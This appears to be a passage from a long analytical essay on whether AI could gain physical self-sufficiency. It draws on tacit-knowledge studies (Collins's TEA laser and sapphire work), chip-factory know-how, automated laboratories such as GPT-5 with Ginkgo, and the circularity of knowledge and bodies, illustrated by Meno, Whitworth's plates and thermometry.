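The maximum of nine comes from Luuk's choice of numbers, which lets even the weaker agent find the best test one time in ten. In the example of the million explanations, good choices made the search about 25,000 times as fast. Luuk's agents also cannot invent a quicker test or run several at once, and a superintelligence would surely try both. The result for slow tests is more robust, since an agent cannot finish before the tests it needs.

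### New concepts and DeepMind's "embodied bottleneck"

The right explanation may be missing from the list because it requires a concept that nobody has thought of. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues discuss the possibility that AI systems are bad at forming such concepts because they learn mainly from human writing. They call this the "abstraction barrier". They imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models receive, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. Luuk makes a similar point about Archimedes, whose genius could not make up for the lack of observations and mathematical notation that came many centuries later.

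Genewein and colleagues argue that an AI will face an "Embodied Bottleneck" if it has to form new concepts from raw sensor data. It could propose physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but testing them against reality would take as long as the chemical reactions and moving parts require. They doubt that simulation could replace all of these tests, because new organisms and complex weather are too complicated to simulate precisely for long.

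The bottleneck may exist, but nobody yet knows how much it would matter. More capable systems might choose better hypotheses and need fewer experiments. Large groups of AI systems might also far exceed human abilities, even if no single system could get beyond human concepts.

This bottleneck is narrower than the one in the embodiment argument, despite its name. Genewein and colleagues ask how quickly AI could become more intelligent if it had to validate new concepts physically. The AI would not need to own the laboratory, let alone build and repair its own body. It would have to wait for a cell to divide whether people or its own robots ran the experiment. It would not have to repeat checks people have already made, so the bottleneck would not stop it from using existing science to run a power station.

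### Proteins and an unexplained enzyme

By late 2025 AI had advanced biology more slowly than mathematics or physics. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributed this to biology's dependence on laboratory work. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. For the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to make.

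*OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that 35 of the 322 protein designs tested in the laboratory, or 10.9 per cent, bound their targets. At least one design bound each of the five targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a rate of 19 per cent, though a fair comparison would need the same targets and methods.

A protein with a random sequence would almost never bind a chosen target, so the models had done most of the searching before the laboratory work began. If each design has an independent 10.9 per cent chance of binding, testing 40 of them gives about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that binds. But the models had selected all 322 designs as promising, and only the laboratory tests showed which 35 bind. Those 35 would need further experiments to show what they do in a living body.

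The models did much better when they altered proteins that already worked. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70 per cent) bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66 per cent) kept their ability to bind. An unreleased OpenAI model scored 43.7 per cent on a computer benchmark, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion, but those designs have not yet been tested in a laboratory. In earlier work with the company Retro Biosciences, OpenAI cautioned that evaluating protein models only by computer is often of limited value, because a better score may not make a protein more useful.

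Machines' knowledge of proteins also comes largely from past experiments. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which learned to predict the shapes of most proteins in 2020, trained on well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century. So the Singularity enthusiasts of the 2000s were right that a machine would learn to predict how proteins fold, but it took a great many experiments, as Kelly had said it would. An AI that started today would already have the results of those experiments.

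In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported a discovery made by searching existing DNA data. Claude agents were looking for families of proteins that nobody had yet characterised, and one agent found repeated sequences resembling those of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, described the agent as spotting the repeats by eye.

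Anthropic called these results early, and in early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes did. The company has built its own laboratory to test such hypotheses.

Biologists worked out the function of CRISPR mostly from recorded DNA sequences, then confirmed it by experiment. Researchers in Japan came across the repeats in 1987. In 2005 several groups compared the DNA between the repeats with databases, found that some of it matched viruses, and proposed that it belonged to an immune system. An experiment confirmed this in 2007 by showing that bacteria that survived a virus had inserted pieces of the virus's DNA between their repeats. A superintelligence might have reached the 2005 hypothesis as soon as the databases contained enough sequences, perhaps saving years. But a person or machine would still have had to expose bacteria to the virus to confirm it.

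## Practical know-how in laboratories and factories

An experiment like the one that confirmed what CRISPR does takes skill as well as a good hypothesis, and the published account seldom contains everything a newcomer would need to repeat it. Manuals for factory machines have similar gaps. Both leave out tacit knowledge, which workers use but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. A superintelligence might recover some of this knowledge from other records or work it out, but it would have to learn by practice any that words could not convey.

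### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew the standard distinction between knowing a fact, such as that Turin is in Italy, and having an ability, such as knowing how to play the piano. He rejected the view that skilled people act intelligently because they first consult the right facts or rules. Consulting a rule is itself something people can do well or badly, and if doing it well always required consulting another rule first, nobody could ever start.

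The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the obvious reply that people often use what they know without consulting it, as when someone leaving a room turns the door knob without thinking about it. But Ryle also argued, more simply, that a bad player could learn every relevant truth about a game and still play badly. If so, a longer manual won't by itself make its reader skilled, because the reader still has to be able to apply each new instruction.

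Some philosophers still maintain that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. They have to explain the case of a learner whose instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully says that this is a way the learner could swim. The learner now knows a fact about how to swim but would still sink. One answer is that a person who can swim knows this fact in a practical form. Carlotta Pavese compares this form to a computer program, which breaks a task into operations that the system can already execute. On her account, instructions work for a reader who can already perform the basic operations. A robot that could already align a lens and thread a cable might build a laser from a manual, but a robot without those abilities would know the instructions and still be unable to follow them.

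Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." His best-known example is riding a bicycle. Most cyclists don't know how they keep their balance, and some have a wrong idea, but they stay upright. Polanyi allowed that researchers could identify some of what a cyclist's muscles do, so "cannot tell" applies to the cyclist and not necessarily to an observer. But he thought such studies would always be incomplete, because a learner who had mastered each movement separately would still have to discover the knack of combining them.

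Polanyi found the same thing in purely intellectual skills. Medical students read lists of symptoms but learn to diagnose at the bedside, and people recognise a friend's face without being able to say how. The British police of his time had a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was only one clue among others. Software can now recognise faces very well, although nobody ever wrote down the rules for doing so. Neural networks learned the task from labelled photographs, and their makers still cannot fully describe how they do it.

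Machines can acquire some tacit knowledge from examples without anyone putting it into words. A neural network stores a learned skill as a set of numbers, which an engineer can copy to a thousand robots of the same design, whereas every human apprentice has to learn the skill from scratch. A robot still has to learn the skill first, or somebody has to record enough people using it. A copied skill may also work less well on a robot with worn joints.

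### A laser that nobody could build from papers

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how know-how spreads by following physicists who were trying to copy a new laser, the TEA laser, which uses carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 and announced it in early 1970. The device was fairly small, and the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Somebody who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

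In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to (*The TEA Set*, 1974). Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several had tried. Laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning one that had a working laser, or by hiring its staff, and they often had to go back after a first failure. Collins added in a 1985 book that nobody had succeeded with the help of a go-between who had not built the laser. An AI that had only read about lasers would be that kind of go-between.

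Scientists deliberately withheld some information. One of the Canadian physicists told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that its authors have done something, but never enough to let anyone else do it. A British scientist said he told visitors the truth but "not the whole truth". Even open discussion could fail, because the successful laboratories didn't know which details mattered. One laser worked only because of an electrical property of its transformer that its builders thought insignificant. Another laboratory gave visitors equations for the shape of the electrodes and left them with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One group found these electrodes impossible to make. But another group filed them roughly to shape and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both versions worked.

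Collins qualified this conclusion. He accepted that somebody might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and a British and a French laboratory had built a more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians built theirs. The early articles were also written mainly to claim credit for being first. A later one gave scale drawings, photographs and part numbers, but the American laboratory that set out to follow it first telephoned its authors to check.

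Decades later, Collins's *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* divided tacit knowledge according to whether anyone could make it explicit. Relational tacit knowledge is "tacit for no deep reason", because somebody is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what a colleague needs to hear. Collins now put much of what the laser builders knew in this category. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, like balancing on a bicycle, and he thinks science could in principle explain it. Collective tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a society, and he sees no way at present to make it explicit. Bakers use all three together. Collins argues that a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but that judging how imperfect a loaf can acceptably be requires knowing the society that will eat it.

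Waymo's cars now drive in traffic, despite two earlier arguments that computers never could. As Lowney (2026) recounts in *The Rise of the Machine*, Dreyfus held that computers could never drive because driving relies on bodily skills that nobody can spell out as instructions. Collins held that they could never drive in traffic because traffic is social. Either driving needs less of this bodily and social knowledge than the two men thought, or a machine can learn enough of it from examples.

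Collective knowledge may also be the easiest kind for a self-sufficient AI to do without. A chip made after humanity had gone would only have to work, and would not have to please people as bread does. Relational and somatic knowledge would still matter, because a technician's unrecorded trick for seating a valve affects the chip regardless of who it is for.

### Pork fat and patience

Another of Collins's cases shows how long unwritten details can hold up capable people. Physicists in Moscow had reported since about 1980 that sapphire crystals vibrate for an extraordinarily long time after being struck, which made sapphire a promising material for mirrors in gravitational-wave detectors. They measured values of *Q*, which indicates how slowly the vibration dies away, as high as 400 million. No laboratory elsewhere measured more than about 50 million until the summer of 1999.

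Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a Glasgow group that had exchanged week-long visits with the Russians in 1998 and still failed. The group succeeded in June 1999, when a Russian colleague came back for another week. His habits made the difference. He hung the crystal from a much shorter thread than the Glasgow group used, and he made most of his trial runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the time each one took. The thread needed a trace of grease, which he took from pork fat or the skin behind his ear. Above all, he kept making tiny adjustments for days, when the Glasgow group would have accepted a repeated low result as the answer.

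Nearly all of this can be put into words, since Collins did so in a few pages. The exception is the right amount of grease, which one of the Glasgow physicists could judge only by looking at the mark the thread left. Nobody had written down the rest because nobody had known it needed saying. Collins suggested that scientists report how many attempts a result had taken, so that others would know how long to persist. A visit was not the only way to succeed, since an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had independently confirmed the Russian result.

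The crystal can easily lose energy by accident, which makes the result too low. The Glasgow group kept going through months of such results because working beside the Russians had led them to trust the higher figure. An AI trying to restart an abandoned factory would have an advantage here, because it would be running on chips the factory had made and so would know that the process could work.

### If every chip worker vanished

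In his debate with Cotra, Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem, and he doubted that textbooks covered them.

A simple calculation shows why small omissions could matter so much. Suppose a chip goes through 1,000 steps, each of which succeeds with probability *p*, and that any failure ruins it. If the failures are independent, the share of chips that work, called the yield, is

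*p*¹⁰⁰⁰.

If making a chip takes 1,000 steps and each step succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of the chips work. At 99.9 per cent the yield falls to 37 per cent, and a crew that got each step right 99 per cent of the time would produce only about one working chip in 23,000.

Cotra gave two replies. One is that AI systems would already have learned the Taiwanese workers' know-how, because companies would profit from training AI to do their jobs. The know-how would then outlast the workers, but this is inherited help, and it depends on the training having happened in time. Lee accepted that some AI might by then hold the information the others needed, but he wasn't sure that the incentive was strong. He assumed that chip factories had already automated most of their routine work and that the remaining workers were there largely to fix machines, so replacing them would save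 wages without making the factory much faster. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories, since TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, cannot keep up with demand from AI companies.

Collier, the moderator, pointed out that training an AI on one highly specific chip-making process might be profitable, but that chips also depend on many components from further up the supply chain, whose makers have less incentive to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of that work. Her first reply therefore applies better to the best-paid jobs in the chain than to the obscure ones, and a lack of either can stop a factory.

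She also replies that AI systems may become very good at learning unfamiliar jobs. They would read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. People already run chip factories this way. An advertisement for a Yield Excellence Engineer at TSMC's factory in Arizona lists "designing and executing experiments" to find the sources of defects. A superintelligence could compare far more data than a human engineer and would retain the results of every earlier trial.

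If each trial meant spending three months making a complete chip, 40 trials in succession would take ten years. Engineers avoid much of this delay by inspecting chips partway through production and testing a few steps at a time. Low yield could also come from only a few steps. If 995 steps were perfect and five were going badly wrong, finding and fixing those five would restore production. The time needed to restart would depend on how many settings had been lost, how many problems could be tested separately, and whether anything irreplaceable broke during the trials.

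Lee's estimate of decades is for ordinary people, so a superintelligence with capable robots should take less time. Without such robots, it might take longer than people would, because the machines the vanished workers left behind were built for human hands.

### Moving a chip factory to Arizona

No country has lost all its chip workers, but TSMC has spent more than five years moving part of its production from Taiwan to the United States. It announced the project in 2020 and planned to reach full production at the first Arizona factory in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the company could not find enough skilled staff to install its advanced equipment and had pushed the date back to 2025. The start of the second factory slipped from 2026 to 2027 or 2028.

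Once the equipment was running, early production in Arizona reached a yield 4 per cent higher than that of comparable factories in Taiwan by October 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the first factory was increasing its output and contributing to profits. It is now supplying Apple with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026).

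TSMC sent people to pass on know-how, as the laser laboratories had, but on a vastly larger scale. TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026) reported that more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers had gone to Arizona on three-year postings. If all of them stayed the full term, they would contribute over 3,000 person-years of skilled work. Know-how also has to be transferred again for each new generation of chips. In late 2025, Arizona engineers were going to Taiwan in batches to learn the next two manufacturing processes, according to Wccftech's *TSMC’s Arizona Plant Is Sending Engineers In Batches To Taiwan* (2025). GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reported that TSMC aims to start volume production with the first of these processes in Arizona in the second half of 2027.

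The delays had several causes, so they are a poor measure of tacit knowledge. Fortune mentioned problems with safety and management, and TSMC complained about water, regulation and visas as well as a shortage of labour. Nor did anyone try to run the factory from documents alone, so the project didn't test whether that would have worked. It does show that a new workforce can match an experienced one within a few years if the experienced one helps, which Lee's vanished workers could not do. However, an AI trying only to survive could keep making the old chips instead of learning a new process every few years.

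### How an automated laboratory works

Laboratories have used machines for routine work since the 1950s. The AutoAnalyzer, which went on sale in 1957, let one technician run 60 blood tests an hour, and by the 1990s drug companies were screening hundreds of thousands of compounds a day, according to Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science*. Those machines repeated a fixed sequence. In a newer kind of automated laboratory, software also chooses the experiments, using the results of each set to choose the next.

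In 2023 researchers in Berkeley reported that their automated A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists examined the data and argued that it had made no new materials, because the software had misread X-ray measurements of compounds that were mostly already known.

In the largest recent demonstration, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory to find a cheaper way to make a protein. They used cell-free protein synthesis, in which the protein-making machinery of bacteria works in a liquid mixture instead of in living cells. The mixture's many ingredients affect one another, so the best recipe is hard to predict. The result was easier to read because the test protein glows green, so a machine can measure its brightness to determine how much the mixture has made.

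Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a loop with five stages:

1. GPT-5 designs a batch of mixtures for a plastic plate with 384 small wells. Each plate tests 78 mixtures four times over, alongside samples for comparison.
2. A checking program rejects designs that the laboratory could not carry out, such as those that call for an ingredient it does not have.
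3. Other software turns the accepted designs into commands for the machines.
4. Robot arms and a track carry the plates between machines that dispense the liquids, keep the mixtures warm and measure the glow.
5. The measurements go back to GPT-5, which analyses them, writes notes on what might explain them and designs the next batch.

The laboratory repeated this cycle six times in six months, testing about 36,000 mixtures in total on more than 580 plates. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record, and produced 27 per cent more protein per litre.

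The mixtures usually took 20 hours to react, so testing 36,000 of them one after another would have taken more than 80 years. The machines avoided this by running thousands side by side. But a round still took a month on average, and about three weeks towards the end. Since each reaction took less than a day, much of that time went on preparation, queues for machines and changes between rounds. A better-organised laboratory could shorten all of these without speeding up the chemistry.

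### What software, machines and people did

GPT-5 chose the mixtures and interpreted the results. It also suggested more than 20 new ingredients, several of which ended up in the best recipes. Some had been critical to the previous record, and GPT-5 proposed them before it had seen the paper describing that record. Only two of the 480 plates in the six rounds had fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 had made a mistake converting units, and the wells contained only two sugars. The count of two excludes designs that the checking program had already rejected. Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail.

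The machines did the repetitive handling. They measured out tiny volumes of liquid, moved plates, timed reactions and recorded brightness far faster and more consistently than people could have.

People did the rest of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote the procedures that the machines followed, grew the bacteria, extracted their contents, and prepared, loaded and unloaded the ingredients. They presumably also cleaned and repaired the equipment. An outside company produced the DNA in bulk. After the second of the six rounds, the team bought whichever of GPT-5's suggested ingredients were on sale, but most of the enzymes it suggested were not, so it had to work without them.

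Odd results took both software and people to sort out. In the first round, GPT-5 noted that supposedly identical mixtures were giving very different amounts of protein, with a typical spread of more than 40 per cent. The staff then had to test the ingredients by hand to find the cause, and they reformulated some that were forming solids or dispensing inaccurately. The typical spread then fell to 17 per cent.

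The headline figure also came from work done by hand. Mixtures usually yield more protein in small tubes than in plates, probably because they get more oxygen. The previous record also came from tubes, so people retested the best mixtures in them. The mixture that cost $422 a gram made about 3 grams of protein per litre in tubes, but only 0.3 in the machines' plates. Another mixture did better in the plates, making 0.7 grams per litre compared with about 0.25 for the previous record mixture, but its results varied a great deal.

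It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5. The biggest jump came in the fourth round, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper on the previous record. But the staff had also just improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. The experiment didn't compare GPT-5 with human scientists or a simple search program using the same machines and budget. The winning approach may also be specific to the glowing protein. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, a standard test showed only six clearly, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

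OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work needed people to improve procedures and handle ingredients, and that such details still require "experienced operators". GPT-5 is old by the standards of late 2026. Its successors would probably choose better experiments and make fewer mistakes with units, but they would still need people to load the plates.

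### Work that still needs a scientist's hands

Ginkgo's machines could do so much because engineers had built the laboratory around plates of a standard size. Most laboratories, however, are full of equipment designed for people. According to Nautilus, scientists use an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of instrument, and manufacturers have automated only a few hundred. Michelle Lee, founder of the robotics company Medra, said an automated centrifuge costs $80,000 and an ordinary one $2,000. Medra therefore uses general-purpose robot arms to operate ordinary instruments. Scientists correct the robots as they would a new research assistant, for instance by telling them to go deeper with a pipette or to touch its tip to the wall of the tube first.

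Such corrections turn some unwritten technique into a record that other robots can use. They work best when a scientist can see what went wrong and say so. Grace Chahyadinata, a graduate student in neuroscience at Harvard, described an operation for which this is much harder. She implants tiny lenses in the brains of mice so that researchers can watch neurons at work, and has done it hundreds of times. Fixing an anaesthetised mouse's head in position can take a beginner half an hour. The surgeon then finds the right part of the brain using landmarks on the skull, which differ from one mouse to the next. "A lot of these things aren't teachable," she said, and she repeatedly struggled to explain to a student what she knew.

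Some of this skill could probably be recorded. If researchers photographed each skull and later checked where the lens had ended up, a model might learn to choose the target from the photographs, much as neural networks learned to recognise faces. Chahyadinata would not have to explain her judgement. But she also relies on touch, and said the operation would be hard to do by sight alone. A robot would need sensors to detect what she feels, and practice would be expensive, since every failed attempt would use up an animal.

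Roboticists disagree about how soon machines will manage work like this. Medra's founder said the company would switch to humanoids in three years, a prediction that Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, called "science fiction". The founder then said that full human dexterity was more like five to ten years away. The case for optimism is that robots without a sense of touch have recently done tasks that experts thought required it. In late 2025 the company Physical Intelligence got robots with simple grippers and ordinary cameras to spread peanut butter, turn a key and turn a sock inside out. Holson, who had chosen these tasks because he thought current methods would fail at them, concluded that useful handling might need more data rather than new inventions. Nathan Lepora, who studies robot touch at the University of Bristol, called relying on vision alone "not a safe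 bet" and said he had yet to see such robots use tools properly.

A superintelligence could avoid some of this work by choosing experiments that suit machines, as Ginkgo's laboratory did by making proteins without living cells. It would have less choice when studying how a whole animal responds to something. Cells in a dish can replace the animal in many experiments, but a person or machine still has to experiment on the animal to find out where its responses differ from those of the cells.

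## Is the argument circular, and does the circle hold?

A machine that takes over a scientist's experiments has to come from somewhere. Premises 3 to 5 of the embodiment argument suggest that an AI could not make one for itself, because designing the machine would take results that only the machine could produce. Let *B* be a body good enough to run the necessary experiments, and let *K* be the knowledge needed to build it. The circularity objection makes three claims:

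- A system cannot build *B* until it has *K*.
- A system cannot obtain *K* until it has *B*.
- The system starts with neither.

If all three are true, the system never gets *K* or *B*. Suppose it did, and first had *K* at time *t*(*K*) and *B* at time *t*(*B*). Building *B* requires *K*, so *t*(*K*) must be earlier than *t*(*B*). But obtaining *K* requires *B*, so *t*(*B*) must also be earlier than *t*(*K*), which is impossible.

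The reasoning is valid, but it applies only when *K* and *B* each arrive complete. Two things that depend on each other now may have developed together. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture slides, retells the philosopher of science Hasok Chang's example of a bridge and a street named after each other. When the town had one bridge, people called the road over it Bridge Street. Once the town had several bridges, people needed a name for the old one and called it the Bridge Street Bridge. The enzymes that read a living cell's DNA form a similar loop.

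In the objection, *K* also tends to stand for two different kinds of knowledge. An AI might want a laboratory robot to find out how the immune system responds to a new virus. Building the robot would require knowledge about motors, seals and pipettes, much of which people wrote down long ago, but not knowledge of the immune response. The circularity is most serious when the missing knowledge is about the machinery itself, such as how to make a robot finger that survives a year of factory work.

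### Meno's paradox

Plato's *Meno*, written in about 385 BC, contains an argument with the same structure. Meno has tried three times to define virtue, and Socrates has refuted each attempt. Meno then asks how Socrates can look for something when he does not know at all what it is. In the passage Haslanger quotes in *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, he also asks how Socrates could tell that he had found it, even if he came across it. Socrates turns the problem into a dilemma. A person cannot search for what he knows, because he has no need to, or for what he does not know, because he does not know what to look for.

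The standard answer is that partial knowledge is enough to begin. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato*, Socrates rejects the choice between complete knowledge and complete ignorance, and illustrates the states in between with a geometry lesson. He asks an uneducated slave how to double the area of a square. The slave suggests doubling the sides, but he can count and has enough true beliefs to see that this makes the square four times as large. Socrates's questions eventually lead him to the right answer, which is to build the new square on the diagonal of the old one.

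Some scholars take Meno to mean a complete mental blank, which any true belief would end. David Ebrey's *Meno's Paradox in Context* (2014) objects that Socrates has already said he does not know "at all" what virtue is, without meaning that his mind is blank. If Ebrey is right, a few true beliefs may not fully answer Meno, because the searcher still has to recognise what he is looking for when he finds it.

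Good results are often easier to recognize in physical work than in ethics. An AI that could not have designed a good pump can still measure whether one leaks. Some failures are harder to detect, as when a faulty test passed hundreds of the simulated robot's failed attempts.

The answer to Meno also applies to *K* and *B* if they come in degrees. A crude body can produce enough knowledge to build a somewhat better body, which can then run a somewhat harder experiment. Each body depends on earlier knowledge and each piece of knowledge on an earlier body, so nothing has to exist before itself. The circle makes it strictly impossible to acquire *K* and *B* only if they are all-or-nothing, meaning that an incomplete body produces no knowledge and incomplete knowledge is not enough to build a useful body.

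Bruiger comes closest to an all-or-nothing view of bodies. He points out that an animal's cells maintain and reorganise themselves on their own scale, whereas a self-repairing robot might consist of parts that cannot repair themselves. He sees a categorical difference between a truly autonomous agent and a tool, although he allows that autonomy appears to be a matter of degree. But a system doesn't need a body in his sense to run an experiment. The dispensers and robot arms that produce measurements in an automated laboratory are tools.

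### Flat surfaces without a flat reference

Toolmakers once faced a physical version of Meno's question. A machinist can check a metal plate against one he knows is flat, but somebody had to make the first flat plate without one. The British engineer Joseph Whitworth perfected a solution in the 1830s. He built on the work of his former employer Henry Maudslay, who had already used three plates, according to the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry for *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box*.

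Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth* reprints Whitworth's account of his method. He coated one plate thinly with colouring and rubbed another over it. The colour came off on the high spots, and he scraped those down until the two plates fitted. Earlier toolmakers had ground their plates, but Whitworth found that grinding never made them accurately flat.

Two plates are not enough, because a bulge in one can fit a hollow in the other. The colour would then spread evenly although neither plate was flat. A third plate exposes the error. Suppose that plate A bulges by 6 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in the middle:

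1. The machinist works A and B until they fit. B now has a hollow 6 micrometres deep.
2. He fits C to A, scraping only C. C now has the same hollow as B.
3. He puts B and C together. They touch round the edges and leave a gap of 12 micrometres in the middle, so he knows that the plates are not flat.
4. He scrapes down the edges of B and C by about the same amount until they fit. If he divides the work exactly equally, both are now flat.
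5. He usually won't divide it exactly, so he repeats the process with a different pair.

In the nineteenth-century manual *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers*, Holtzapffel calls the plate left out of each pair the "arbiter" and gives every plate a turn in that role. *The Whitworth Three Plates Method* (Weinhoffer, 2017) describes a version in which the worker only rubs the plates together in alternating pairs, with abrasive between them. This is less precise than scraping but takes less judgement, so a simple robot could probably do it.

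A little algebra shows why the third plate makes the difference. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the heights of the three plates above a perfect plane at matching points. Two plates fit if their heights cancel, so A and B fit whenever

*a* + *b* = 0,

which allows a bulge of any size. If every pair fits, then *a* + *c* = 0 and *b* + *c* = 0 as well. The only solution is *a* = *b* = *c* = 0, which means that all three plates are flat.

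The worker doesn't have to be very accurate either. If he makes a share *s* of the correction in step 4 on plate B and the rest on plate C, the error is multiplied by |1 − 2*s*|. A 40–60 split reduces the 6 micrometres to 1.2. Even a 30–70 split would reduce the error to about 1 per cent of its original size in five rounds, provided the worker made no new mistakes. Holtzapffel warned that the worker has to take more and more care towards the end to avoid undoing his progress.

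The algebra assumes that the same points meet in every comparison. But the machinist has to turn one plate over to lay it on another, which puts its left side against the other's right. *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*, a web page for machinists, reproduces Jim Ash's demonstration that three identical saddle shapes can therefore pass every comparison. Each has two high corners and two low ones, and the high corners of one plate always meet the low corners of the next. Giving one plate of each pair a quarter turn and comparing them again makes the high corners meet, which exposes the error.

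A plate with four high and four low spots spaced evenly round its centre would also pass this second round, although Ash thought that only flat plates would. Such a surface, for example one whose height in polar coordinates is proportional to *r*⁴ sin 4*θ*, passes because it is the same after a quarter turn. An eighth of a turn would reveal the problem. Comparing things with one another can thus replace an outside standard, but only for errors that the chosen comparisons reveal.

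Flat plates then helped toolmakers make other products more accurately. According to the Linda Hall Library, Maudslay could machine surfaces to a thousandth of an inch, Whitworth's surfaces were a hundred times flatter, and Whitworth's other products became correspondingly more accurate. Whitworth used a flat plane and a fine screw to build a measuring machine with a theoretical resolution of a millionth of an inch, which he showed at the Great Exhibition of 1851.

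*The testing of plane surfaces*, a Royal Society paper of 1912, asserted that making three plates was the only way to originate a true plane. Engineers have since found another way to get flat motion. In *Robots That Generate Planarity Through Geometry*, Kowalewski, Alrashed and colleagues (2026) connected 13 rods into a mechanism whose tip moves in a plane when one joint moves over part of a sphere. They built one from hand-cut wooden dowels. The tip's motion was flat to about 13 micrometres across a workspace 10 centimetres wide, although errors in the lengths of such dowels were typically about ten times as large.

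Kowalewski and colleagues also found a way to set the lengths without measuring them. They start with a rod of any length, make rough copies and multiples of it, and try to join these into closed loops. The loops close only if the rods are near the right proportions, so each gap shows what to change. In a poor first version, the error in flatness was 39 per cent of the error in the rods. One round of corrections reduced this to about 8 per cent, and two more reduced it to 7.3 per cent, close to the best the design allows.

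Crude parts can therefore make something more accurate than themselves. But Whitworth already had iron castings, a planing machine and skilled hands, and Kowalewski's dowels met at hard steel balls held by magnets, which a modern supply chain had produced. The methods remove one small part of *B*, the need for a flat reference or an accurate ruler.

### Thermometers, and people who already had hands

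Scientists have worked their way out of similar circles. Mercury and alcohol thermometers can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagree in between, because the liquids expand differently. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, an experimenter seems to need a thermometer he already trusts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that philosophers call this the problem of coordination, or of nomic measurement. A theory of heat cannot settle which thermometer is right, because nobody can apply the theory to actual objects until they have chosen a way to measure temperature.

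Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes how the nineteenth-century French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault made progress by asking an easier question. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when he varied how they were made. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C. This did not prove that air thermometers were right, but it gave scientists good reason to prefer them. Like the machinist with three plates, Regnault learned from the disagreements between imperfect things.

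Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists start from a system of knowledge that they suspect is imperfect, then use it to improve itself. One of his examples, which the NYU slides also describe, is Daniel Fahrenheit's attempt to measure the temperature of a mixture of two liquids. The mixing vessel warms or cools the liquids unless it is already at the mixture's temperature, which is what Fahrenheit wanted to find out. Chang suggests starting with the vessel at a guessed temperature, measuring the mixture, then repeating the experiment with the vessel at the measured temperature. Suppose the true temperature is 50°C and the vessel accounts for a tenth of the total heat capacity. If the vessel starts at 40°C, the successive readings are 49, 49.9 and 49.99°C.

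The analogy with an AI fails in an important respect, because people began with working bodies. Somebody with no thermometer can feel that one bowl of water is hotter than another. The natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask to get the air out of some water, and found that the water could then reach 112.2°C before it boiled. He could do this without understanding how his arms worked. People had also fed themselves, healed and reproduced long before anyone had a science of the body, so they could survive centuries of failure.

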